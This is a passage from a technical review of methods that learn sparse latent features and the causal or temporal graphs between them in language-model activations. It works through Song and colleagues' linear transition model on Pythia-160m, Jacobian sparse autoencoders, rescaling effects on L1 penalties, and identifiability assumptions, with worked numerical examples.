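Song and colleagues first simulated three latents with four delayed edges, two instantaneous edges and Laplace noise. After training on about 51 million samples, the model closely recovered both matrices. The L1 penalty on $B$ had a weight of only $10^{-8}$. Since the true $B$ has an L1 norm of 3, the penalty added $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to the loss, too little for the experiment to test it. The penalty on $M$ had a weight of $10^{-3}$. With that weight, by the substitution above, the printed loss slightly favours having no instantaneous edges, so it does not explain why training found the right $M$.

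In the second simulation, the number of latents increased from 128 to 1,024, with 50 million training samples each time. The MCC stayed at about 0.9, including well above IDOL's limit of 200 latents, and total computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents. The data came from the same family of linear models that the method fits, so the result shows that training scales when the assumptions are right.

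It is weaker evidence that the method found the instantaneous edges. In these data, each latent receives 0.5 times the one before it. Consider a model that sets $M$ to zero and learns $z_i - 0.5\,z_{i-1}$ in place of each $z_i$. If these differences are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between each one and its true latent is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87.$$

An MCC of about 0.9 is barely above the score of a model that misses every instantaneous edge. Reporting the error in $M$ at each size would show whether the model recovers those edges.

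The delayed graphs were also less sparse than those in the earlier simulations. One in ten entries of $B$ was non-zero, so at 1,024 dimensions a latent had about 102 delayed parents.

### Pythia-160m

Song and colleagues took real activations from Pythia-160m, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates, on 50 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They applied TopK to the latents and used 768, 3,072 or 6,144 of them. They turned off the shuffling of activations that is usual in SAE training because it would destroy the order of the tokens.

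The main examples use 3,072 latents and 20 lags, and combine the lags into one graph by taking the maximum of each coefficient over them. If this maximum is over signed rather than absolute values, it hides inhibition, because a coefficient that is −0.8 at one lag and zero at the other 19 would become zero.

Many of the resulting edges match familiar patterns in text. One edge runs from a feature for nationalities, such as "Japanese", to a feature for nouns that follow them, such as "brands", with a coefficient of 0.81. Another edge, within a token, runs from a feature for months to a feature for full dates, with a coefficient of 0.02.

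Some feature descriptions differ between two lists. One list describes feature 1657 as words for official matters, such as "senate", and feature 1124 as adjectives, such as "fast". The other describes feature 1657 as document tags, such as "!DOCTYPE", and feature 1124 as text-encoding labels. Song and colleagues say that both lists use the same settings and acknowledge that a feature's interpretation can vary between cases. If one trained model produced both lists, the edge of 0.74 from feature 1657 to feature 1124 could reflect political prose, XML headers or both.

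They evaluated the features themselves with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a known property of the text. Absorption measures how often a specific latent takes over cases that a general one should cover, so lower is better. The interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it activates.

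| Measure | Song and colleagues | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | 0.0108 | 0.0110 | 0.0097 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.6736 | 0.6555 | 0.7141 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0139 | 0.0141 | 0.0280 |
| Interpretability (higher is better) | 0.6883 | 0.6791 | 0.6822 |

On these figures, the model is about as good as an ordinary SAE. But the same four numbers also appear in the appendix, labelled as results for a simplified model with 6,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B without delayed edges. If that label is correct, the table has no results for features learned jointly with $B$, and its three columns may not all come from the same language model.

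### What the relation score measures

The main quantitative test on real text uses patterns whose edges are known in advance. In the legal texts, "APPEALS" comes near the start and "AFFIRMED" at the end. In XML files, an encoding label precedes certain tags, and in emails a forwarding or reply marker precedes words such as "Subject" or "Thanks". For each pattern, Song and colleagues found the pair of latents that responded to its two parts but not in contrasting texts. The relation score is the pair's coefficient divided by the standard deviation of all entries in the pooled matrix:

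$$\text{score} = \frac{B_{ij}}{\sigma(B)}.$$

The baseline was an ordinary SAE followed by a regression of each step's latents on earlier ones. The description of this regression does not mention an L1 penalty.

| Method | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, then regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Song and colleagues | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

The appendix gives a narrower margin, 20.02 against 2.39, without explaining the difference.

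These gaps are large, but an L1 penalty can raise the score without improving the target's rank among the entries. If the entries of a matrix are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the target coefficient is 3, the score is 3. In the simplest regressions, an L1 penalty shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. Shrinking by 2 reduces the target to 1 and the standard deviation of the matrix to 0.107, so the score rises to 9.3. In a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, about 12,700 noise entries would be larger than the target before the shrinkage, and all of them would still be larger afterwards.

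If a matrix's only non-zero entry is positive, that entry has a score of 3,072, no matter how small it is.

Taking the maximum over lags also makes the score hard to interpret. The largest of 20 independent Gaussian noise values averages 1.87 standard deviations, with a spread of only 0.53. The score does not subtract this average, so a typical entry of a pure noise matrix would score about 3.6 after pooling, more than the 2.66 reported for emails. Coefficients from a penalised model are not Gaussian noise, so this does not show that the email edge is spurious, but a score of 2 or 3 has no fixed interpretation. The target's rank among all entries would be easier to interpret, and shrinking every entry by the same amount would not improve that rank.

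The missing baseline is the lasso, linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Fitting it to the ordinary SAE's latents, with the same lags and about as many non-zero coefficients, would show whether the gain comes from the penalty or from learning the latents and the graph jointly. If the lasso also scored near 20 on the legal texts, the penalty would account for the gain and joint training would have added little. If it stayed near 1, joint training would have produced latents whose relation is easier to detect.

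### Counting coefficients

The linear model removes the cost of differentiation, but the number of possible edges still grows with the square of the number of latents. With 3,072 latents and 20 lags, the delayed matrices contain

$$20 \times 3{,}072^2 \approx 189 \text{ million}$$

coefficients. The encoder and decoder together have $2 \times 768 \times 3{,}072$, or about 4.7 million. The transition model is therefore 40 times as large as the autoencoder, and larger than Pythia-160m itself. With 30,000 latents there would be 18 billion coefficients, which take 72 GB at 4 bytes each. The Adam optimiser, which Song and colleagues use, stores two further numbers per coefficient and would bring the total to 216 GB before counting gradients.

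TopK reduces the arithmetic but not the storage. One tested setting keeps 25 latents active per token, so predicting the next step uses only 25 columns of each lag matrix and takes about 1.5 million multiplications instead of 189 million.

The amount of data is also a limit. At that setting, two independent latents of average frequency would be active a given number of tokens apart about 3,300 times in 50 million tokens. Two that are each active once in 10,000 tokens would be active that far apart less than once, leaving almost no direct evidence for estimating their coefficient. Using one matrix for all lags, multiplied by a factor that declines with distance, would cut the number of coefficients about twentyfold, but it would force every relation to fade at the same rate.

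### How plausible linear transitions are

Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are nonlinear. They defend the linear model as an approximation that people can read, that other interpretability methods also use, and that can capture much of the variation in activations within a given context. None of their tables shows how well $B$ predicts latents in held-out text. The most direct test of the linear approximation would be to compare its predictions with those of a nonlinear model on the same latents.

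Theory gives better support for the linear decoder. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that discrete hidden concepts generate text. It shows that the representation from which a language model predicts the next token is approximately a linear function of the concepts' log probabilities given the text so far. This result holds under several conditions, including that the text nearly determines the concepts.

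That result doesn't imply that those logarithms change linearly from token to token. Suppose a concept has two values and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each token. If its log-odds given the text so far are $\ell$, then before the next token arrives they should become

$$\log\frac{0.9\,e^{\ell} + 0.1}{0.1\,e^{\ell} + 0.9}.$$

Near zero, this is close to $0.8\,\ell$, so the linear rule is accurate when the concept is uncertain. For example, log-odds of 1 become 0.78, and the linear rule gives 0.8. The rule is poor when the text has made the concept clear. Log-odds of 4 become 2.05, but the linear rule gives 3.2, and no starting value actually leads to more than 2.2.

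Linear models also miss interactions. In the earlier example where one latent's next value is the product of two others, $B$ would contain neither edge if those two were independent with mean zero. In a transformer, the attention weights on earlier tokens depend on the content of the text, so such interactions are likely to be common.

Another line of work asks when a simple objective can undo a nonlinear decoder. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that trains an encoder to give neighbouring observations similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings as a whole close to a standard Gaussian. It involves no decoder, Jacobian or sparsity penalty. They assume independent Gaussian latents that all persist equally:

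$$z_{t} = \rho\, z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta_t.$$

The best encoder then provably recovers the latents up to a rotation or reflection. A linear function of a latent has correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring steps, while a purely quadratic function has correlation $\rho^2$ and a purely cubic one $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear distortion makes neighbouring embeddings less similar. In simulations with up to 1,024 latents, a linear map from the embeddings explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true latents.

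The theorem does not support using this objective to undo the decoder and then a sparse linear model to find the rotation. It assumes that the latents are equally persistent and do not influence each other, so there is no graph to find, and the transition matrix is $\rho I$, which is the same after every rotation. If persistence differs, the encoder may not recover all the latents. In the system $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.3)$, for example, if the embeddings only have to be uncorrelated with equal variance, a quadratic function of the first latent has a correlation of 0.81 between steps. It therefore scores better under the objective than the second latent, whose correlation is 0.3.

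Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among systems with independent latents and stationary additive-noise transitions, only Gaussian latents have this guarantee of linear recovery. Song and colleagues' model has the opposite requirement, since its axes cannot be identified if the noise is Gaussian. The Gaussian requirement is also hard to meet in practice. For images of a two-jointed robot arm, the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the embeddings when the angles were drawn to fit the theory, but no more than 50% when they came from an arm carrying out a task. The drop was smaller when predicting the angles from the embeddings, which explained up to 80% of the variance in one angle and 87% in the other on the task data.

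### Sparse codes and triangular graphs

A linear transition can describe nonlinear dynamics if the code has enough latents. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, prove this by dividing the possible states into cells and giving each cell its own latent, which is 1 when the state is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Take a single variable between 0 and 1 whose next value is its square. With four equal cells, the centres of the first two map into the first cell, the third into the second, and the fourth into itself:

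$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose we divide the state space into cells and encode the current cell as a one-hot vector. Multiplying this vector by a transition matrix then gives the next cell, even for nonlinear dynamics such as squaring. The number of latents grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten variables with ten cells each need $10^{10}$ latents. The matrix is very sparse, but its nonzero entries connect regions of the state space and don't show which variables influence which.

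The practical version of the method learns codes in which 28% to 63% of the latents are active, whereas 25 active latents out of 3,072 is under 1%. Kuang and colleagues tested it by planning robot actions. On the easier task, a linear predictor was enough for both sparse and dense codes. On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, a linear predictor that used only the previous step failed with both. With three steps of history, sparse codes had a success rate 11 to 23 percentage points higher than dense codes, and adding one nonlinear layer increased the advantage to 24 to 57 points. Large transformer predictors did about equally well with either code.

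This is some evidence that combining sparse codes with several lags, as Song and colleagues do, makes dynamics easier to predict with a simple model. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the predictors for sparse codes set negative outputs to zero and those for dense codes do not. Even the simplest predictor for sparse codes is therefore slightly nonlinear. The method also puts no sparsity penalty on the transition matrix, so its results are about prediction, not about recovering a graph.

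Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction*, predict how cells respond over time when researchers disable a gene. They put an L1 penalty on a matrix that controls which latents affect which others at the next step, though the transition can be nonlinear. They add the penalty to remove false edges caused by limited data. Their identifiability theorem relies on differences between experimental conditions and does not use the penalty.

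They also require the matrix to be strictly lower triangular, so that each latent can influence only those after it in a fixed order. This is meant to rule out cycles, but delayed edges cannot form a cycle in time because each runs from one step to the next. The restriction mainly prevents the model from representing feedback, such as two cellular programs that regulate each other. Song and colleagues restrict only the instantaneous matrix, which does need it.

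In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a penalised linear model also performed about as well as their own method. They compared their method with the elastic net, a linear regression with both L1 and squared penalties, on genes that respond to the intervention. Their method was slightly better on one ranking measure (0.931 against 0.925) and slightly worse on another (0.617 against 0.625), but both differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations. The elastic net predicts measured gene expression directly and learns no latents, so this comparison does not test whether the learned graph is right.

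### Fixing the latents first

A simpler procedure trains an SAE, freezes it, and fits a sparse vector autoregression to its latents. Writing $s_{t,i}$ for latent $i$ at token $t$, the second stage solves

$$\min_{b}\; \sum_t \Big(s_{t,i} - \sum_{\tau,j} b_{\tau,j}\,s_{t-\tau,j}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{\tau,j} |b_{\tau,j}|$$

separately for each $i$. This is a lasso. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and standard solvers return exact zeros. An analyst can fit only the latents of interest, or change $\lambda$ without retraining the SAE.

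Song and colleagues tried a version of this by fitting their linear model to the latents of a pretrained SAE for Gemma 2 2B. To keep the problem manageable, they used the 2,034 most frequently active latents out of about 16,000, which still requires 83 million delayed coefficients for 20 lags. After training on 5 million tokens, they found an edge from a feature for function definitions in code to one for variable definitions. They report only examples like this, without relation scores, so the experiment does not show whether freezing the SAE helps or hurts. Selecting by frequency also tends to exclude specialised features, such as those for particular legal terms.

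Freezing the latents prevents the second stage from correcting them. Suppose two latents have persistence 0.9 and 0.3, and the SAE has learned 45-degree blends of them. The regression then finds a matrix with 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere. A larger $\lambda$ can remove both off-diagonal entries, but the variables would still be blends and would only look independent. Joint training could rotate the dictionary back to the true axes if the noise and sparsity terms are weighted heavily enough relative to the reconstruction error.

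## Small entries, few entries and unstable training

Increasing the weight of the sparsity term helps only if training then removes edges. An L1 penalty also falls when the edges' Jacobian entries shrink without reaching zero, and the easiest way to shrink them is to rescale a latent.

### A change of units

Take the two-variable system again and measure the second latent in units ten times larger, so that $w = z_2/10$ replaces $z_2$. The decoder multiplies $w$ by ten and produces the same observations as before. The transition matrix changes as follows:

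$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.04 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The L1 norm falls from 1.6 to 1.24, but all three edges remain and the model makes the same predictions. With even larger units, the norm approaches 1.2, the sum of the diagonal entries.

In general, multiplying each latent $i$ by a factor $d_i$ turns $A_{ij}$ into $A_{ij}\,d_i/d_j$. This preserves the diagonal entries and the product of the entries around any feedback loop. If the second latent influenced the first with strength 0.1, larger units for $z_2$ would shrink the 0.4 edge but enlarge the 0.1 edge by the same factor, so their sum could not fall below 0.4. If a graph has no feedback between different latents, the right units can bring all its edges between latents as close to zero as one likes. A penalty on raw coefficients is therefore least reliable for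 one-way influences, which are the easiest to interpret.

An edge count is 3 in either set of units, and so is the number of open switches in a mask. Another remedy is to express each influence in standard deviations,

$$\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of latent $i$. If the noise has variance 1, the two latents have standard deviations of 2.29 and 1.65, so the edge between them is 0.56. It is still 0.56 after the change of units, because the 0.04 and the second standard deviation have both shrunk tenfold.

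### What fixes the units in each method

For JSAEs, Farnik and colleagues rescale the decoder columns of both SAEs to length 1 after every training step. An output latent that shrinks then contributes less to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss resists the change. It doesn't prevent it altogether. Suppose an output latent should have the value $s$, and that multiplying it by a factor $c$ changes its share of the penalty from $\mu$ to $c\mu$. Minimising $s^2(1-c)^2 + c\mu$ gives

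$$c = 1 - \frac{\mu}{2s^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.4$, a latent with $s = 2$ keeps 95% of its size, while one with $s = 0.5$ keeps only 20%. The penalty therefore shrinks weak latents the most and may permanently remove some from the top $k$. Consistent with this, Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty's coefficient strongly affects how many output latents never or rarely activate, but has only a small effect on the input SAE.

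Penalties on activations have the same problem. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a norm penalty is lowest when every activation is zero, and that this can leave dead latents, which never activate. It uses the Hoyer density instead, which for a vector $v$ with $n$ entries is

$$H(v) = \frac{\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

This measure is 0 when only one entry is non-zero, 1 when all entries have the same size, and about 0.8 for Gaussian entries. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) computes it separately for each latent, across many tokens, so no latent can lower its penalty by shrinking. Applying the measure to a whole Jacobian would be less effective, because it stays the same only when all entries are rescaled together. The change of units above affects just one entry and lowers the density of the transition matrix from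 0.55 to 0.31.

In IDOL, the log-determinant term prevents one way of shrinking the derivatives but not another. In the earlier example with a single latent, the reverse function was $r = 2z_t - 1.8z_{t-1}$. Dividing $r$ by ten would make both derivatives ten times smaller. But the term $\log|\partial r/\partial z_t|$ would fall by 2.3, while the smaller noise values would raise the average Gaussian log-density by only 0.5, so the prior would fit worse.

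Multiplying the latent by ten, so that $w = 10z$, while keeping the noise values fixed changes the reverse function to $r = 0.2w_t - 0.18w_{t-1}$ and reduces its L1 norm from 3.8 to 0.38. The log-derivative term again falls by 2.3. But the encoder's distribution over the latent is now ten times as wide, so its log-density falls by the same amount and the KL term stays the same. The decoder can undo the scaling. Enlarging the latents therefore lowers the transition terms in Li and colleagues' loss without removing any edges. A fixed density for the latents at the first time step, such as a standard Gaussian, would limit their size.

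The linear model of Song and colleagues has no log-determinant in its printed loss. If both noise terms have an average size of 1, measuring $z_2$ in units ten times larger lowers their sum from 2 to 1.1 and also lowers the L1 norm. The likelihood used in linear ICA includes the log-determinant of the encoder, which would add 2.3 to the loss for this change, more than the 0.9 drop in the noise term. Without the log-determinant, weight decay has to prevent this shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) includes the squared size of the parameters in its general SAE loss to prevent the same kind of degenerate solution. If a latent shrinks tenfold, its decoder column has to grow tenfold, so the column's squared length grows a hundredfold.

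### Counting large derivatives

The main sparsity measure for JSAEs is the share of the 1,024 active Jacobian entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold such as 0.01. This measure also fails to distinguish between smaller entries and fewer entries. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, 62% of them exceed the 0.01 threshold. Dividing every entry by five reduces that share to 1.2%, although their relative sizes stay the same.

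Farnik and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it by comparing several norms of the Jacobian. The $L_p$ norm is

$$\|J\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The larger $p$ is, the more the norm depends on the largest entries, and $L_\infty$ is the size of the single largest one. If a Jacobian only becomes smaller, all its norms fall by the same proportion. If it becomes sparser, L1 falls much more than $L_\infty$. The difference is clear for a matrix with one entry of 1 and 99 entries of 0.1:

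| Matrix | L1 | L2 | L4 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.90 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All entries halved | 5.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the small entries divided by ten | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaged over a million tokens in layer 4 of Pythia-70m, the Jacobians of JSAEs were slightly smaller than those of ordinary SAEs, but most of the difference followed the pattern in the last row. Uniform shrinkage is therefore not the main reason JSAEs have fewer large entries, at least in that layer.

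Many of a JSAE's output latents could still shrink while a few with large derivatives keep their size. This could make the Jacobian look sparser without removing any edges. Something similar happens in the two-variable system, where the change of units lowers L1 by 22%, L2 by 8% and L4 by 1%, and leaves $L_\infty$ at 0.9. The reconstruction loss limits this shrinkage, but reconstruction suffers most in the output SAE. Reporting the derivatives in standard deviations would show how much of the effect is due to smaller latents.

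The SCALAR test avoids needing a threshold by removing connections. Fillingham and colleagues rank the connections using integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from zero to the input latent's actual value and multiply the average by that value. For a linear function, this gives the input's whole contribution to the output latent, regardless of the input's units. JSAEs scored better than ordinary SAEs in the two middle layers and worse in the outer two, and the reported overall improvement was 8.54%. So in some layers, having fewer entries above 0.01 may not mean that fewer connections matter.

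### Trained and random transformers

Farnik and colleagues also compared trained Pythia models with copies whose weights they had reset to random values. Heap and colleagues found that the latents of ordinary SAEs are about as interpretable in random transformers as in trained ones, which raises the question of whether SAEs detect anything the model has learned. The Jacobians, however, had fewer entries above the thresholds in trained models than in random ones, with both ordinary SAEs and JSAEs. Switching from ordinary SAEs to JSAEs also made a larger relative difference in trained models. Farnik and colleagues take this as evidence that Jacobian sparsity reflects computation learned in training.

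This comparison relies entirely on threshold counts, for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m. If training only multiplied the MLP's output by 0.2, the output activations would shrink fivefold. With decoder columns of length 1, the output latents and every derivative would shrink with them. In the Gaussian example, the share of entries above 0.01 would fall from 62% to 1.2%, even though the MLP had learned nothing. Fixing the length of the columns prevents an SAE from arbitrarily rescaling its latents, but it does not correct for the size of the model's activations.

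The larger relative improvement in trained models has the same weakness. Imagine that the Jacobian penalty halves every entry in both models:

| Standard deviation of entries without the penalty | Share above 0.01 without the penalty | Share above 0.01 with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 80% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 32% | 5% |

The penalty appears far more effective in the second model only because its entries were smaller to begin with.

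The norm comparison does not resolve this, because it covers JSAEs and ordinary SAEs but not trained and random models. If training instead makes the MLP's derivatives larger, threshold counts understate how much sparser the trained Jacobian is. Computing the same norms for the trained and random models would show which is the case.

Even a ratio such as L1 to L2 depends on the scale of individual latents. If a model's activations were ten times larger along the direction of one output feature, and later layers compensated, the network would compute the same function, but the corresponding row of the Jacobian would be ten times larger. Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its input latent and dividing by that of its output latent would correct for both this and the overall scale. Until someone compares trained and random transformers this way, the difference between them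 is only suggestive.

### Training two autoencoders at once

In their first design, Farnik and colleagues passed the input SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ through the MLP and trained the output SAE on the result. Every update to the input SAE therefore changed the output SAE's training data. At the start of training, $\hat x$ was meaningless, so the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from. Through the Jacobian penalty, the output SAE then made the input SAE less stable too.

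They solved this by passing the model's true activation $x$ through the MLP instead, so neither SAE can change the data the other learns from. Only the Jacobian penalty now connects the two SAEs. This is also more faithful to the language model, since both SAEs learn to reconstruct activations that actually occur in it.

It probably also removes the need for second derivatives of the MLP during training. If the slopes $D$ in the closed form of the Jacobian come from the same pass through the MLP, they depend only on $x$ and the MLP's fixed weights, so training can treat $D$ as a constant. This is slightly inconsistent, because the function $f_s$ that defines the Jacobian applies the MLP to $\hat x$. The slopes at $x$ and $\hat x$ are close only if the reconstruction is good.

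Farnik and colleagues also phase in the penalty over the first 5% of training, or about 15 million of 300 million tokens. A full penalty at the start would act on derivatives between latents that do not yet represent anything. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, who use masks, tighten the limit on edges more gradually, over half of training.

### Jumps, kinks and temperature

The gradient of a JSAE's loss contains no information about which latents TopK should select. Suppose two output latents are tied for the last place in the top $k$, and the absolute values in their Jacobian rows add up to 2.0 and 0.2. Selecting the second instead of the first would reduce the sum in the penalty by 1.8. But the derivative of TopK is 1 for selected latents and 0 for all others, so the gradient does not reflect this difference. The penalty can cause the second latent to be selected only indirectly, by shrinking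 the first one's encoder row until the second has the larger activation. The loss jumps when the selection changes, but averaging over many tokens makes these jumps less severe.

Networks built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, present a similar difficulty for a penalty on a learned transition. Consider one hidden unit:

$$f(z) = w_2\max(0,\, w_1 z + b), \qquad J = \begin{cases} w_1 w_2 & \text{if } w_1 z + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } w_1 z + b < 0.\end{cases}$$

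With $w_1 = w_2 = z = 1$ and $b = -0.9$, the unit is active and $J = 1$. Lowering $b$ to −1.1 would switch the unit off and remove the influence at this point. But $J$ does not change when $b$ changes slightly, so the penalty has no gradient with respect to $b$. The penalty can only reduce $w_1 w_2$, which makes the influence smaller instead of removing it. The slope of a smooth function such as tanh changes gradually, so the penalty can also adjust $b$. The Pythia models use GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU.

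However, smoothness does not produce exact zeros. The L1 penalty pushes an entry towards zero with the same force however small the entry is. If each training step moves an entry by 0.005, an entry of 0.003 becomes −0.002, then 0.003 again, and keeps alternating. Lowering the learning rate, as Farnik and colleagues do over the last 20% of training, makes these movements smaller but does not stop them. The group penalty on first-layer weights avoids the problem by setting small groups of weights to zero directly. Training cannot set a Jacobian entry to zero in this way because the entry is not a single weight.

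Masks replace these difficulties with the choice of temperature, since cooler masks have noisier gradients. For a switch that is open with probability $p$ at a low temperature $T$, the derivative of the mask value has an average of about $p(1-p)$ and a variance of about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{6T} - p^2(1-p)^2.$$

With $p = 0.73$, the average is 0.2. The standard deviation is about 0.5 at a temperature of 0.1 and 1.8 at 0.01. Lowering the temperature tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many draws to estimate the gradient with the same precision.

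### A linear model can also fail to train

A linear model has none of these problems with derivatives, but Song and colleagues still had trouble training theirs. Some batches of text destabilised training, and the researchers cut off their loss charts at 5 to keep them readable. Most settings eventually converged. Training was steadier with TopK, and it was steadier with 3,072 or 6,144 latents than with 768.

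The order of the data may have contributed. Farnik and colleagues shuffle activations across 32 batches to reduce the variance of the training signal. Song and colleagues had turned shuffling off, so neighbouring examples probably came from the same documents. With 20 lags, shuffling windows of 21 consecutive tokens would preserve the order within each window while mixing the documents.

Their test of the sparsity weight $\beta$ suggests a more serious problem. It used 3,072 latents, five lags and a weight of 0.1 on the noise term. Lower is better in every column after the first.

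| Sparsity weight $\beta$ | Reconstruction loss | Noise term | L1 of $B$ | L1 of $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0126 | 0.1522 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0126 | 0.1496 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.005 | 0.0126 | 0.1504 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0128 | 0.1448 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0126 | 0.1550 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0128 | 0.1582 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| 1.0 | 0.8950 | 3.7682 | 0.0053 | 0.0007 |

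Penalising the L1 norm of $B$ more heavily made it larger. This cannot happen if training finds the best solution for each weight. Suppose the fit term is $F_1$ and the L1 norm $P_1$ in the best solution for a weight $\beta_1$, and $F_2$ and $P_2$ in the best solution for a larger weight $\beta_2$. Then

$$F_1 + \beta_1 P_1 \le F_2 + \beta_1 P_2, \qquad F_2 + \beta_2 P_2 \le F_1 + \beta_2 P_1.$$

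Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2 - \beta_1)(P_2 - P_1) \le 0$, so $P_2$ cannot exceed $P_1$.

In the table, the model trained without a penalty is better on all four measures than the models trained with weights of 0.1 and 1.0. It therefore has a lower loss than either of them, even under the loss they were trained to minimise, so training failed to find a much better solution that existed. This failure, rather than a trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, explains the very poor reconstruction at a weight of 1.0, since the graph there is not sparser by this measure.

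Song and colleagues suggest that a stronger penalty makes the loss surface sharper. The Adam optimiser may also be responsible, because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If a coefficient receives almost no gradient except from the penalty, its step size depends mainly on the learning rate, here 0.01, and hardly at all on $\beta$, so it could keep overshooting zero. With no penalty it would hardly move, which would explain why the L1 norm is lowest at $\beta = 0$.

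Song and colleagues conclude from the table that the relations are inherently sparse, but the L1 figures do not establish this. The figures must be averages or normalised in some other way, because a matrix with coefficients near 1 could not have a total of 0.0007. If 0.0003 is the average size of the 47 million delayed coefficients, their total is about 14,000, which could come from 14,000 coefficients of size 1 or from 47 million of size 0.0003. Counting the coefficients above several thresholds, measured in standard deviations, would distinguish these cases.

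Their test of the noise weight $\alpha$ has the same problem. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the noise term from 0.14 to 0.53 and the reconstruction loss from 0.013 to 0.112. The reconstruction loss was slightly lower, at 0.0118, with a weight of 0.01, but it was 0.0227 with no noise term. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 reduced the noise term from 4.38 to 0.14. Some of this thirtyfold drop may reflect better predictions, but smaller latents would also lower the noise term. Dividing the noise by the size of the latents would separate the two effects.

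### Penalties and limits on the number of edges

An L1 penalty shrinks real edges along with false ones. If it moves every coefficient 0.1 closer to zero, the three influences in the two-variable system fall from 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. After the change of units, the middle coefficient is 0.04, so the same penalty would delete a real edge. Refitting the model without a penalty, using only the surviving edges, can undo the shrinkage but does not restore deleted edges.

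Once the model satisfies a limit of three edges, nothing pushes the remaining coefficients towards zero. The units also do not matter if the fit term is a likelihood with a learned noise variance for each latent. For a small system, a limit on the edge count is therefore better in principle, and it is closer to what the identifiability theorems require.

In practice, it replaces one difficulty with others. The analyst has to choose the limit, and the search over masks can settle on the wrong graph, as it often did in Lachapelle and colleagues' denser simulations. The method also needs a switch for every possible edge, which would mean 900 million switches for two SAEs with 30,000 latents each, whereas a JSAE stores nothing for each pair.

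For JSAEs, a limit on the reconstruction error looks more practical. The best penalty coefficient varies between layers and models, and searching for it is unreliable. Fillingham and colleagues attribute their JSAE's poor result in layer 0 to a badly tuned coefficient, even though they chose the best of twelve. Training could instead raise the coefficient while the reconstruction error stays within, say, 2% of an ordinary SAE's, and lower it otherwise. Baumgartner and colleagues used the same kind of constraint, minimising the number of paths subject to a limit on prediction error. A JSAE trained this way would still minimise an L1 norm, so its penalty should use derivatives measured in standard deviations to avoid rewarding smaller latents.

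## How far the guarantees reach in practice

Analysts can rarely check the assumptions of the identifiability theorems directly, because they concern unobserved latent variables. But some assumptions have testable consequences, and others can be compared with systems whose true variables are known.

### Invertible decoders and oversized dictionaries

An invertible decoder is plausible when a few latents produce a large observation, as in the image and video experiments with Jacobian penalties and masks. Invertibility fails if part of the latent state isn't visible in the observation, for example when one object moves behind another.

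Language-model dictionaries break this premise whenever they have more latents than the activation has coordinates. Take a decoder from three latents to two coordinates:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation (1, 1) could come from the third latent alone or from the first two together. Song and colleagues use dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents for 768 coordinates. In a footnote to their proof, they argue that a decoder with sparse latents can still count as invertible, citing research on overcomplete dictionaries. In the small example, if at most one latent is active at a time, (1, 1) can only come from the third. More generally, two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each differ in at most $2k$ positions, so they give different activations if every set of $2k$ dictionary columns is linearly independent. With $k = 25$, any 50 columns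 must be independent in a 768-dimensional space, which is not demanding.

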